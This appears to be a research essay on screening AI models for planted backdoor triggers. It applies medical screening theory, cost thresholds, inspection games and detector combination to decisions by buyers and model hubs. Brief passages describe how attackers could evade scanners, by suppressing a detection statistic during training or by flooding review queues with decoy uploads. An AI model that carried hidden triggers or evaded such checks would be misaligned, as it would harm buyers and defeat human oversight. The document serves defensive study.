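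A likely explanation is that readers who expect few cancers demand stronger evidence before they report one. This also reduces false alarms, so it isn't always a mistake. But it means that a test with many cancers overstates the share of cancers the same readers will find in everyday work.

Expectations of this kind do not affect software, and a scanner with a fixed threshold classifies a model the same way however rare poisoned models are. In the re-reading of NLST scans, a computer program detected 70 of the 74 missed cancers. But the problem returns when a person has to judge the scanner's output. An analyst who had just read 2,000 lists of harmless candidates might miss a candidate trigger like the Microsoft scanner's "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU", which a person who knew that most models in a test were poisoned would notice at once.

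Evans and colleagues' method would also work for checking human reviewers of AI models. A hub could occasionally add a known poisoned model to the review queue and record whether the reviewer catches it.

### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

In 1968 the World Health Organization published *Principles and Practice of Screening for Disease*, in which Wilson and Jungner set out ten criteria for deciding when screening is justified. Health authorities still use versions of them. The table applies each criterion to hidden triggers.

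| Criterion | Hidden triggers | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| The condition is an important problem | A trigger could give an attacker control of a computer, but nobody has publicly confirmed a real attack through the weights | Uncertain |
| An accepted treatment exists | The buyer can reject the model and use another | Usually |
| Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Rejecting a model is easy, but few buyers can confirm that an alarm is true | Partly |
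| The condition has a recognisable early stage | The trigger is in the weights before anyone activates it, though scanners can recognise only some kinds | Partly |
| A suitable test exists | Scanners detect some triggers, but no test has shown a false-positive rate low enough for a public hub | Not yet |
| People find the test acceptable | Scanning does no damage to a model, though a supplier may refuse to share the weights | Usually |
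| Experts understand how the condition develops | Nobody knows how often people plant triggers or how often a planted trigger leads to harm | No |
| There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | Definitions of a true finding differ | No |
| The cost is reasonable compared with other spending | Some scans cost very little, but the cost of investigating alarms is unclear | Uncertain |
| Screening is a continuing process | A hub can scan every new upload and every new version | Yes |

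Screening for hidden triggers compares most favorably with medical screening in the treatment available after a positive result. A cancer patient may need surgery or chemotherapy, but a buyer can often replace a suspicious model with a similar one. This also makes false alarms less harmful, at least when a good replacement exists.

The weakest points are the test, the lack of knowledge about how triggers lead to harm, and the lack of an agreed policy. Together they make it hard to justify scanning every model on a public hub and acting on each alarm, but they matter less for a buyer with a particular reason for suspicion. Wilson and Jungner wrote about screening apparently healthy people, and doctors need much less justification to test a patient who already has symptoms. A model is more like that patient if its supplier has a motive to sabotage it or if it behaves oddly in ordinary use.

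None of the ten criteria explicitly requires a trial showing that screening reduces harm. The NHS-Galleri trial shows why that matters. Cancer is an important health problem, treatments exist, and the test has few false alarms, but late-stage cancers did not become less common during the trial.

### How poisoned models differ from tumours

Galleri's detection rate held steady at about 27% in the second and third rounds of screening. Unlike tumours, attackers can adapt to a test, so a scanner's detection rate could keep falling after its developers publish the scanner. A large trial of a scanner would measure its detection rate only for the attacks in use at the time.

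Doctors also have a better way to settle an alarm. A biopsy that contains cancer cells is nearly conclusive, and half of the people with a positive result in PATHFINDER 2 had a resolution within 48 days. Ruling cancer out is harder. In the first PATHFINDER study, which tested Galleri on 6,662 participants, the median time to a resolution was 57 days for true alarms and 162 days for false ones. In PATHFINDER 2, doctors gave a whole-body scan to 63 people after a targeted investigation had found nothing, and 7 of them had cancer. This imbalance is more extreme for investigators of AI models. Finding a working trigger proves that the model has one, but failing to find one proves little, and there is no standard examination equivalent to a biopsy.

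The most important difference may be that a missed cancer usually causes symptoms, after which a doctor diagnoses it and, in England, it enters a national registry. That is how the trial's researchers knew that the blood test had missed 2,114 cancers. A missed trigger may never be discovered, so nobody can calculate a scanner's detection rate for real attacks.

Registry data also suggest that some apparent false alarms were correct. Of the 303 people with a false positive in the first round, 54 had a cancer diagnosis in one of the next two rounds. At the trial's average rate, only about nine would have. In 44 of the 54 cases, the cancer was in a place that the first test had predicted. Doctors had probably missed the cancer in many of these cases when they followed up the first test. An analyst who wrongly dismisses an alarm about an AI model is unlikely ever to learn of the mistake.

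## The costs of error and the threshold they imply

A buyer who can't find out whether an alarm is true still has to accept or reject the model. The better choice depends on how likely poisoning is and how bad each mistake would be. A 4% chance of poisoning might be acceptable in a model that summarises meetings but not in an agent that administers a company's servers.

### What a false alarm costs

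The most visible cost is analyst time. *Beyond the Hype* (2020), a cost comparison of four malware detectors, assumes that an analyst spends one hour ($70) checking an alarm and another four hours ($280) responding if it is real. Checking an alarm about an AI model would probably take much longer than an hour, because analysts have no standard test that settles whether a model has a hidden trigger.

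Analyst time may still be a small part of a false alarm's cost. *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems* (Ulvila and Gaffney, 2003) also counts the loss to users whose computers run worse during an investigation. For an acquired model, the equivalent loss is the delay to the project waiting for it. If the buyer then rejects a clean model, someone has to find, test and install a substitute, which may be less accurate or more expensive to run. At the same $70 hourly rate, a hypothetical 40 hours of investigation would cost $2,800, and 160 hours of replacement work would cost $11,200. If the delay cost another $6,000, the false alarm would cost $20,000, with the investigation making up 14% of that.

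A false alarm can also harm the supplier. A buyer who quietly chooses another model does an innocent supplier little damage, but a hub that removes the model and labels it malicious could ruin the supplier's reputation. A buyer's estimate of its own losses won't include this harm. A hub should count it, although there seems to be no published estimate of its size.

False alarms also reduce trust in the scanner. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (Iannacone and Bridges, 2019) quotes the team behind the 1998 DARPA test of intrusion detectors, who wrote that hundreds of false alarms a day make a system almost unusable because analysts can't believe its alerts. This harm is hard to assign to a single alarm. If false alarms led staff to ignore a third of all alarms, a scanner that detects 88% of poisoned models would stop only 59% of them.

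### What a missed poisoned model costs

The nearest figures for the cost of a miss come from studies of data breaches. IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.99 million among 602 organisations that had a breach. About one in five reported an attack on its AI models or applications. Among the most expensive kinds of attack was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The average loss from it was $5.89 million. Prompt injection is probably the closest match to a hidden trigger, since in both cases an outsider's input makes the model act against its owner's interests.

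These averages cover only attacks that succeeded. The cost of a miss is the expected loss from accepting a poisoned model, so it must account for the chance that nobody ever uses the trigger. If, as a guess, one in three accepted poisoned models led to a loss of $5.89 million, a miss would cost about $2 million on average.

The loss also depends on the size of the organisation. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) found that 24% of insurance claims by companies with at least $2 billion in revenue reached $5 million, compared with 0.7% of claims by smaller companies. Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) puts the median publicly recorded loss at almost $3 million and advises organisations to base estimates on their own size and sector. For a small company, an estimate of $2 million may be far too high.

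The model's access probably matters even more. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) examined 50 of the largest incidents that affected several organisations at once. Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, which accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. The study recommends considering what access each partner has as well as whether the partner is secure. The same advice applies to an acquired model, because one that can only return text to a person can do much less damage than one that can run commands or read customer records.

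IBM found that 92% of the organisations with an AI-related breach lacked proper access controls for AI. Only 40% of all organisations in the study used such controls on AI models and data, so the victims were less unusual than the 92% suggests. Rates of AI incidents were similar for open-source models and models from outside vendors, which suggests that security around a model matters more than which of these sources it comes from.

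A compromise through a supplier seems to add fairly little to the cost of a breach. Citing the same IBM research, Cycode (2026) reports that a business-partner or supply-chain compromise added $227,250. This was the largest increase among 30 factors, but less than 5% of the average cost. Such breaches took an average of 258 days to find and contain.

### The cut-off for rejecting a model

Let $p$ be the probability that a model is poisoned, given everything the buyer knows. Let $F$ be the cost of rejecting a clean model and $M$ the cost of accepting a poisoned one, each compared with making the right choice. Accepting the model has an expected cost of $pM$, and rejecting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$. The buyer should therefore reject when

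$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

The cut-off depends only on the ratio of the two costs. It is 50% if a miss and a false alarm cost the same, and 1% if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm.

Dividing the first inequality by $(1-p)M$ turns it into odds: the buyer rejects when $p/(1-p)$ exceeds $F/M$. The odds after a scan are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, so for a base rate $\pi$ the scan result must satisfy

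$$\text{likelihood ratio} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi} \times \frac{F}{M}$$

The first factor on the right is large when poisoned models are rare, and the second is small when a miss is much worse than a false alarm. A scanner can therefore be worth using even if it seems useless when judged by the base rate alone.

Doctors have had the same rule since the 1970s, when Pauker and Kassirer worked out when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. As Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, explain, their treatment threshold is

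$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + B/H}$$

where $B$ is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and $H$ is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Rejecting a model corresponds to treatment, so $B$ is $M$ and $H$ is $F$, and the formula becomes $F/(F+M)$.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also describe a mistake that buyers of AI models could easily make. If doctors define a disease by the outcome they want to prevent, they can count the risk of that outcome twice, once in the probability of disease and once in the benefit of treatment. For a buyer, if $p$ is the probability that someone planted a trigger, $M$ has to include the chance that an attacker uses it, but if $p$ is already the probability of harm, $M$ should be the full damage.

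They also multiply the benefit by the share of harm that treatment prevents. Rejecting a model prevents nothing if the substitute is poisoned too or if the attacker has another way in. If rejection prevented only half of a $2 million loss, $M$ would be $1 million. With a false alarm costing $20,000, the cut-off would rise from about 1% to about 2%.

Doctors have not used the threshold model widely, partly because the thresholds it gives can look implausible compared with those they use in practice. One explanation is that people give extra weight to mistakes they would regret. An employee who expects blame for accepting a poisoned model, but none for rejecting ten clean ones, would probably set the cut-off lower than the employer's costs justify.

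The cost model in *Beyond the Hype* assumes 125,000 files a year, of which 1.16% are malware, and a maximum loss of $2,000 per missed file. An immediate true alarm costs $350 in checking and response, so it saves $1,650. A false alarm costs $70. The cut-off for checking a file is therefore 70 / (70 + 1,650), or about 4%. A random file has only a 1.16% chance of being malware, so checking every file would cost more than checking none. By these figures, the totals would be about $9.2 million and $2.9 million a year. All four real detectors did better than either option.

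That cost model also assumes that damage grows with time and reaches half its maximum after 15 minutes. One detector flagged 6.42% of harmless files and took 15 seconds on average, while another flagged 0.71% and took about 17 minutes. They caught almost the same share of malware. Applied to these averages, the formulas give a cost per file, excluding licences and upkeep, of about $17 for the first detector and $21 for the second. If both gave instant results, the second would be cheaper, at about $13. The same reasoning applies to a buyer who scans a model before using it, because a poisoned model does no damage during the scan. Accuracy should therefore count for more than speed when choosing a model scanner.

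### A worked example

If a false alarm costs $20,000 and a miss costs $2 million, the cut-off is 20,000 / 2,020,000, or about 1%. The example scanner detects 88% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones.

If 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned, a flagged model has a 4.2% chance of being poisoned. Accepting it has an expected cost of about $84,000 (4.2% of the $2 million cost of accepting a poisoned model), and rejecting it has an expected cost of about $19,000 (95.8% of the $20,000 cost of rejecting a clean one). Rejecting flagged models saves about $65,000 per alarm on average, even though about 96% of the alarms are false.

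If 1 in 10,000 models is poisoned, a flagged model has a 0.44% chance of being poisoned. The expected cost is about $8,800 for accepting it and $19,900 for rejecting it. Rejecting flagged models therefore loses the buyer about $11,000 per alarm on average, so the buyer would do better to ignore the scanner or not run it.

The next table gives the expected cost per model of three policies, leaving out the cost of running the scan.

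| Base rate | Accept every model | Reject flagged models | Reject every model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $200,000 | $24,360 | $18,000 |
| 1 in 100 | $20,000 | $2,796 | $19,800 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $2,000 | $640 | $19,980 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $200 | $424 | $19,998 |

At a base rate of 1 in 10, rejecting every model has the lowest expected cost, because even a model that passes the scan has a 1.3% chance of being poisoned, which is above the cut-off. Scanning helps only when the result could change the decision. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer's later paper, makes this point with two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment without testing below the testing threshold, and treat without testing above the test-treatment threshold.

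Both thresholds follow from the likelihood ratios. An alarm from the example scanner multiplies the odds of a hidden trigger by 44, so it raises them to the required 1 to 100 only if they start at 1 to 4,400 or higher. A clean result multiplies the odds by about 0.12, so it brings them below 1 to 100 only if the base rate is below about 7.5%. This scanner is useful for base rates between about 1 in 4,400 and 7.5%. At $100 per scan, the cost of running it raises the lower end to about 1 in 3,500.

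Ulvila and Gaffney calculated the same kind of range for an intrusion detector, assuming that a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm. Responding to alarms made sense when intrusions made up between about 1 in 15 million and 1 in 140 attempts to use the system. The lower end is far below the model scanner's mainly because the detector's strictest setting wrongly flagged only 2 in 100,000 harmless sessions.

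A buyer can also change the cut-off by changing what the model is allowed to do. The costs of a miss below are invented, and a false alarm costs $20,000 in each row.

| Use of the model | Cost of a miss | Cut-off | Base rate above which rejecting flagged models pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises text for a person to read | $20,000 | 50% | 1 in 45 |
| Writes code that a person reviews | $300,000 | 6.3% | 1 in 660 |
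| Runs commands with access to company systems | $5 million | 0.4% | 1 in 11,000 |

An alarm may justify rejecting a model as an agent but not as a summariser. Restricting a model's permissions also reduces the damage from triggers that the scanner misses, which changing the threshold cannot do.

### When the costs and the base rate are uncertain

Few buyers know these costs to within a factor of ten. If a false alarm costs between $5,000 and $50,000 and a miss costs between $200,000 and $10 million, the cut-off could be anywhere from 0.05% to 20%. For the example scanner, the base rate above which acting on alarms saves money on average could then be anywhere from about 1 in 88,000 to 1 in 180.

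The ranges assumed earlier imply that a flagged model from a supplier with a motive for sabotage has at least a 4% chance of being poisoned, so a buyer with a 1% cut-off should reject it. A flagged release signed by a known developer has at most a 0.4% chance, so the buyer should accept it unless a miss would cost much more than $2 million. For popular fine-tunes and unknown uploads, the ranges extend to both sides of the cut-off, so the right decision is unclear.

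A buyer who can't narrow the range of base rates can decide by averaging over it. The expected costs of accepting and rejecting flagged models are proportional to the numbers of poisoned and clean models, so only the average base rate matters. Suppose a buyer thinks 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000 are equally plausible for an unknown upload. The average is about 1 in 990, close to half the higher rate, because the lower one adds almost nothing. An alarm then implies a 4.3% chance of poisoning, and the buyer should reject the model. A buyer who used 1 in 5,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, would get 0.9% and narrowly accept it.

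The miss cost is also an average, so a 1% chance of a $100 million disaster adds $1 million to it, even if most misses cost very little. Ulvila and Gaffney use single estimates for costs and note that probability distributions would give similar results, since the decision depends on expected costs. Single estimates work only if the costs and the base rate are unrelated. If attackers concentrate on companies where a trigger would do the most damage, those companies should use a higher base rate as well as a higher miss cost.

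Iannacone and Bridges recommend testing which inputs most affect the result, and found that earlier studies rarely did this. In the worked example with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, rejecting flagged models is worthwhile as long as the scanner's false-positive rate is below about 8.8%. A test with no false alarms on 33 clean models would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below this limit, provided those models resemble the ones the buyer will scan. Showing that half of all alarms would be true would take about a hundred times as many clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues' 13 clean models are too few even to show that the rate is below 8.8%, but the 50 that Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used for each base model would be enough.

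Even a careful cost estimate can be wrong in ways that are hard to test. *AI ATAC 1* (2023), an evaluation of commercial malware detectors, describes attack costs as notoriously hard to estimate. It also warns against adding a fixed cost for every alarm, because staff have limited time. Once that time is used up, further alarms add nothing to wages but go unchecked.

### Other ways to set a threshold

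Most scanners produce a score, so a buyer can choose among several thresholds. The best one depends on the base rate. The table gives the expected cost per model at three thresholds for an invented scanner. At the middle threshold, it matches the example scanner. The costs of error are again $20,000 and $2 million.

| Setting | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Cost at 1 in 100 | Cost at 1 in 1,000 | Cost at 1 in 10,000 |
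|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 60% | 0.1% | $8,020 | $820 | $100 |
| Middle | 88% | 2% | $2,796 | $640 | $424 |
| Loose | 98% | 8% | $1,984 | $1,638 | $1,604 |

A buyer choosing between two settings should consider only the extra alarms that the looser one adds. Moving from strict to middle catches another 28% of poisoned models and flags another 1.9% of clean ones, so the extra alarms have a likelihood ratio of about 15. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000 the required ratio is about 10, so this move is worthwhile. Moving on to the loose setting is not, because the alarms it adds have a ratio of only 1.7 and cost more than they save. A buyer who considered all the loose setting's alarms together would miss this, because their overall ratio is about 12.

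A common alternative is to fix the false-positive rate, for example at 2%. This is simple and doesn't require an estimate of the base rate. But the buyer would then use the middle setting whatever the base rate, and at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 that setting costs more than accepting every model without a scan ($200).

Ulvila and Gaffney reject the use of a target false-alarm rate, including the one Axelsson proposed, because it leaves out the costs of errors. In data from the 1998 DARPA test, 43 of 660,000 network sessions were intrusion attempts. If a miss costs 500 times as much as a false alarm, the best of their detector's five settings was the loosest, which flagged 15 in 100,000 harmless sessions and caught 72% of intrusions. The strictest setting flagged only 2 in 100,000 but caught 60%, and its expected cost works out about 40% higher. They also reject the area under the curve (AUC)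 for comparing detectors, because a buyer uses a detector at only one setting.

A team with limited staff may prefer to fix the number of investigations and examine the models with the highest scores. A hub that receives 3,000 models a day and can investigate five alarms would have to choose the strict setting, because the middle one would raise about 60. With the costs in the table, the strict setting is right at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 but not at 1 in 1,000, where catching more poisoned models would justify hiring more people. Attackers could also exploit the fixed number of investigations by uploading dozens of harmless models designed to score highly, which would fill the queue and leave a poisoned model with a slightly lower score unexamined.

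A third approach is to choose the option with the lowest worst-case cost. If the buyer makes no assumption about the base rate, every model might be poisoned. Rejecting every model then costs at most $20,000 each, while even the loose setting could cost $40,000, so under this approach the buyer would buy nothing. The approach is more useful when the buyer limits the range of possible base rates. For unknown uploads, with base rates from 1 in 50,000 to 1 in 500, the middle setting has the lowest maximum cost, at about $880 per model. However, if the true rate is 1 in 50,000, the buyer pays about $405 per model instead of the $36 it would pay with the strict setting. That may be reasonable for an organisation that couldn't survive a large loss, since minimising the average cost treats a 1% chance of losing $100 million the same as a certain loss of $1 million.

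### How attackers respond to screening

So far the base rate has been a fixed number, but attackers choose whether to poison models, and screening may influence that choice. Game theorists study such situations as inspection games, in which one side decides whether to break a rule and the other decides whether to check.

In a simple version, the buyer can screen a model at a cost $c$, which includes the expected cost of false alarms. Screening detects a poisoned model with probability $d$ and then prevents a loss of $M$, so its expected benefit is $\pi d M$. If the benefit exceeds the cost, every buyer screens and poisoning becomes less attractive. If it falls below the cost, buyers stop screening and attackers return. The only stable point is where the two are equal:

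$$\pi^* = \frac{c}{d\,M}$$

For the example scanner, false alarms cost an average of $400 per model (2% of $20,000). If we leave out the cost of running the scan, the equilibrium base rate is 400 / (0.88 × 2,000,000), or 1 in 4,400. This is also the base rate above which acting on alarms saves money on average, because in equilibrium attackers poison just enough models to leave buyers indifferent.

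False alarms therefore do harm beyond the work they cause. If each false alarm cost $40,000 instead of $20,000, screening would become less worthwhile, and attackers could poison 1 in 2,200 models before buyers had a reason to screen more. Halving the false-positive rate would lower the equilibrium poisoning rate to 1 in 8,800.

Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2002), in *Assessing the Value of Detective Control in IT Security*, analysed a more detailed game between a firm and dishonest users of its computers. A detector lets the firm concentrate on users who set off an alarm instead of investigating users at random. They found that a detector usually helps the firm or makes no difference, but can encourage attacks and leave the firm worse off.

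A detector can reduce or increase attacks, depending on whether investigating every alarm is enough to deter attackers. Suppose an investigation costs about 1% of the damage it would prevent, and the detector has the example scanner's error rates. Without a detector, about 1% of users attack in equilibrium. If investigating every alarm is enough to deter attackers, the detector lowers this share to 1 in 4,400. If it isn't, the firm also has to investigate some users who raised no alarm. These users are less likely to be attackers, so investigating them is worth the cost only when attacks are more common overall, and the share of users who attack can rise to about 7.5%.

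Cavusoglu and colleagues also found that reducing false positives adds more value than an equal improvement in detection for firms that benefit from a detector. Their later paper, *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, concludes that a firm's benefit depends on how it configures the detector's two error rates.

The simple game also determines how often buyers screen. An attacker who gains $g$ from an undetected poisoned model and loses $l$ if caught is indifferent when buyers screen a share

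$$\rho^* = \frac{g}{d\,(g+l)}$$

of models. If the gain and the loss are equal, buyers screen about 57% of models. But an attacker with an anonymous account may lose almost nothing when caught. With a detection rate of 88%, even screening every model deters attackers only if the loss is at least 14% of the gain. Below that, they keep poisoning models whatever buyers do, and the base rate depends on how many attackers there are and how many models they can produce.

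The game also assumes that attackers know how often buyers screen and that buyers notice when poisoning becomes more common. Neither is likely while nobody can measure the base rate. The game treats the detection rate as fixed, but *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* shows that an attacker who knows the paper's detection statistic can suppress it during training without weakening the trigger. If attackers halved the detection rate this way, the equilibrium base rate would double.

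A hub may do better than the simple game predicts by announcing its policy in advance. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir (1995) discuss this in *Inspection Games* as leadership, where the inspector publicly commits to a strategy before the other side acts. If gains and losses are equal, a hub that credibly promises to screen slightly more than 57% of uploads makes poisoning unprofitable. False alarms then cost the hub about $230 per upload, compared with an expected loss of about $450 in the equilibrium without a commitment. The hub would have to keep screening even after attacks stopped, when every alarm would be false and managers would be tempted to cancel the programme.

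### Waiting before acting on an alarm

A buyer doesn't always have to decide at once. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* studies what a firm should do when attackers are so rare that a single alarm is weak evidence. Acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless, so the paper proposes waiting-time policies, which specify how long to wait after an alarm before acting.

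The paper derives the best waiting time with dynamic programming, a method that makes each decision by accounting for its effect on later ones. Because the result is difficult to use in practice, the paper also develops a simpler "myopic" policy. In simulations, the myopic policy behaved much like the best one and did better than two common alternatives, the Bayes policy and "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of alarms. The simulations don't show how much a real security team would save.

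Later work adds other choices. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008) compares waiting with changing the detector's settings. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) considers actions that disrupt normal service, such as resetting a server to remove a possible intruder. In a Markov decision process, the chance of moving between states, such as from secure to compromised, depends on the action taken. A defender can therefore use the model to weigh the disruption of a reset now against the risk of a security failure later.

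Waiting helps only if new evidence arrives. A network user who keeps working may set off more alarms or start to look harmless, but an unchanged model gets the same score from the same scanner next week. New evidence would have to come from elsewhere, such as a reply from the supplier or a report by another user of the model.

Waiting also costs more if the model is already in use. Suppose a flagged model has a 4.2% chance of being poisoned, and a poisoned model would cause an expected loss of $2 million, spread evenly over a year. Each day of waiting then costs about $230, or $2,300 for ten days. Immediate rejection has an expected false-alarm cost of about $19,000. Waiting ten days is therefore worthwhile if a clean model has at least a 12% chance of being cleared in that time. If the buyer hasn't started using the model, or can remove its access to important systems while waiting, the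 main drawback is the delay to the project.

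## Confirming an alarm with a second test

Running the same scanner again on a flagged model adds very little. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, the language model that judged one-page summaries of weight changes reviewed 31 pages twice and gave each page the same verdict both times. To learn more about an alarm, a buyer needs a different test, preferably one that makes different mistakes.

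### Screening in stages

A hub can run a quick test on every model and a slower test only on the models the quick test flags. BAIT, the scanner that searches for a hidden reply, would need about 25 years to scan a million models. Suppose the hub first runs a quick test with the example scanner's error rates, a detection rate of 88% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If 1 in 1,000 models is poisoned, the quick test flags 20,860 models, which BAIT could scan in about six months. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) describes how BAIT itself saves time in the same way, by first extending each candidate reply by a few tokens and then completing only the promising ones.

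Suppose the slower test detects 90% of poisoned models and wrongly flags 1.8% of clean ones (invented figures). An alarm from this test then has a likelihood ratio of 50.

| | Poisoned models | Clean models | Share poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the first test | 880 | 19,980 | 4.2% |
| Flagged by both tests | 792 | 360 | 69% |

The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same result, because the likelihood ratios multiply:

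$$\frac{1}{999} \times 44 \times 50 = \frac{2{,}200}{999} \approx 2.2$$

Odds of 2.2 to 1 are a probability of about 69%. This figure assumes that the tests err independently, so the second test wrongly flags 1.8% of the clean models that the first wrongly flagged, the same rate as for other clean models.

Poisoned models that the first test misses never reach the second, so the two stages together detect only 79% of poisoned models. The usual remedy is to make the first test more sensitive. *Time for a diagnostic sea-change* describes this approach for tropical diseases, with a highly sensitive test followed by a highly specific one, and notes that the second can be more expensive because fewer people need it. If the hub lowered the first test's threshold so that it caught 98% of poisoned models and wrongly flagged 8% of clean ones, the two stages would detect 88% of poisoned models. The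 hub would then have to run the slower second test on 80,900 models instead of 20,860, and precision after both stages would be 38%.

The rarer poisoned models are, the more tests are needed to confirm an alarm. If 1 in 10,000 models is poisoned, two alarms leave only an 18% chance of poisoning, and a third independent alarm with a ratio of 50 raises it to 92%. HIV programmes follow the same logic. The World Health Organization requires two positive tests for a diagnosis where at least 5% of people have HIV, and three where fewer do (Kosack, Shanks and colleagues, 2017, *Designing HIV Testing Algorithms Based on 2015 WHO Guidelines*). Cameroon has a rate of 2.7%, so it needs to move from two tests to three, according to *Verification of False Reactivity in HIV Rapid Diagnostic Tests*.

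### When two tests make the same mistakes

The 69% figure depends heavily on the two tests being independent. In the next table, the second test's detection rate stays at 90%, and the only change is how many of the first test's false alarms the second test repeats.

| Share of the first test's false alarms that the second repeats | Likelihood ratio of the second alarm | Chance of poisoning after both alarms |
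|---|---|---|
| 1.8% (independent) | 50 | 69% |
| 5% | 18 | 44% |
| 10% | 9 | 28% |
| 30% | 3 | 12% |
| 90% | 1 | 4.2% |

A second test that flags 30% of the clean models that the first test wrongly flagged is weak confirmation, even if it flags only 1.8% of clean models overall. A buyer who knew only the overall rate would calculate a 69% chance that a model flagged by both tests has a hidden trigger, when the actual chance is 12%.

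Medical data show how much correlated errors can weaken the evidence from a second positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) analyses a stool test for bowel cancer that 1,309 patients took twice. The first round wrongly flagged 129 of the 1,299 patients without cancer. The second round flagged 63 of those 129 again (49%), but only 48 of the other 1,170 (4%). The second round also flagged eight of the nine cancers found in the first, so a second positive had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.8, compared with about 9 if the errors had been independent.

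Different tests can share errors too. In Kosack and colleagues' samples from six African clinics, a rapid HIV test called Determine gave 124 false positives. A second brand, Vikia, was also wrong on 46 of them (37%), but on only about 1% of the other HIV-negative samples. A third, Stat-Pak, was wrong on six of the 124 (5%). One possible cause is that different brands use the same antigens, the viral proteins that bind HIV antibodies in the blood. The samples included unusually many unclear cases, so these percentages may be higher than a clinic would see.

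*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* provides the closest measurement for hidden triggers, because it tested a simple script on the same pages as the language model. The script flagged 61 of 960 clean models (6.4%). The language model wrongly flagged 12, and the script also flagged 8 of those. If their errors were independent, we would expect the script to flag fewer than one of the 12. Even if the script flagged every poisoned model that the language model caught, its alarm would have a likelihood ratio of at most 1.5 as a second test. Twelve models is a small sample, but even if the script repeated only 35% of the language model's false alarms, the lower end of the 95% interval, the ratio would be at most about 2.9.

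The script and the language model made the same mistakes, probably because they used the same evidence. *Agentic Security* (2026), a review of automated security testing, similarly treats two prompts to one language model as a single detector. It recommends that the second stage use a different kind of evidence, a model from another provider, or a rule-based check.

Scanners can also err together because they share training data. Two classifiers trained on the same 400 example adapters may both flag a clean adapter if its training recipe is missing from those examples. Shared reference models cause a similar problem. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* measured the resemblance between clean fine-tunes of one base model. Two scanners that don't correct for this resemblance could both mistake a property of the base model for a trigger.

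Buyers usually have no figures for how often two tests make the same errors. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that manufacturers of medical tests typically don't report how their tests' results depend on those of other tests. Vendors of model scanners could measure this by running two scanners on the same clean models and counting the models that both flag. They would need many models, since a scanner with a 2% false-positive rate produces only about 100 false alarms in 5,000 clean models.

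### What TrojAI found when it combined detectors

TrojAI had many detectors for the same models, so its testers could check whether combining them helped. In one study of the first nine rounds, they took the best detectors in each round and trained a program to turn their confidence values into one. They tried LASSO, a form of regression that can drop detectors that add little, and a support vector machine, which used all of them.

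The testers scored the results by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Lower scores are better, and answering "50%" for every model scores 0.693. On withheld models, at least one combination beat the best single detector in five of the nine rounds. In round 5, LASSO reduced the loss from 0.241 to 0.152. In round 8, on question answering, the best single detector scored 0.399 and LASSO scored 0.483. The support vector machine scored 0.701, slightly worse than answering "50%" every time.

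Reese and colleagues suggest that the combinations fitted their training data too closely and that the detectors were too similar. The average correlation between pairs of detectors ranged from 0.68 to 0.87, depending on the round and the set of models. This doesn't directly measure shared errors, because accurate detectors also agree when they are right. Better evidence is that about 7% of the clean models were wrongly flagged by at least half of the teams' best detectors. If six detectors each independently flagged 10% of clean models (invented figures), three or more would agree on only 1.6% of them.

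In a second study, the testers combined detectors with random forests, which average the outputs of many decision trees. The table gives the losses on withheld models.

| Detectors used | Round 3 (traffic signs) | Round 6 (review sentiment) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single detector | 0.293 | 0.296 |
| All detectors from the best single team | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Small selection from several teams | 0.149 | 0.218 |
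| All eligible detectors | 0.148 | 0.203 |

In round 3, five detectors from three teams did almost as well as all 17. Variety seems to matter more than number, which would make sense if detectors from the same team share more errors. The method of combining detectors also matters. With the same seven detectors in round 6, LASSO and the support vector machine both did worse than the best single detector.

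A buyer can't easily reproduce these results, because the programs learned from hundreds of models that the testers already knew to be clean or poisoned. The losses also come from sets in which about half the models were poisoned, so they don't show how useful a second alarm is when poisoned models are rare.

### Rejecting on any flag or only when all tests flag

A buyer with two test results needs a rule for combining them. Under an any-flag rule, the buyer rejects a model if either test flags it. Under an all-flag rule, the buyer rejects it only if both do. If the tests err independently and have detection rates $d_1$ and $d_2$, the combined rates are

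$$d_{\text{any}} = 1-(1-d_1)(1-d_2), \qquad d_{\text{all}} = d_1 d_2$$

The same formulas give the combined false-positive rates, so the any-flag rule raises both the detection rate and the false-positive rate, and the all-flag rule lowers both. Screening in stages applies the all-flag rule with less work, because a model that passes the first test doesn't need the second. Under the any-flag rule, screeners have to run the slower test on every model that passes the first.

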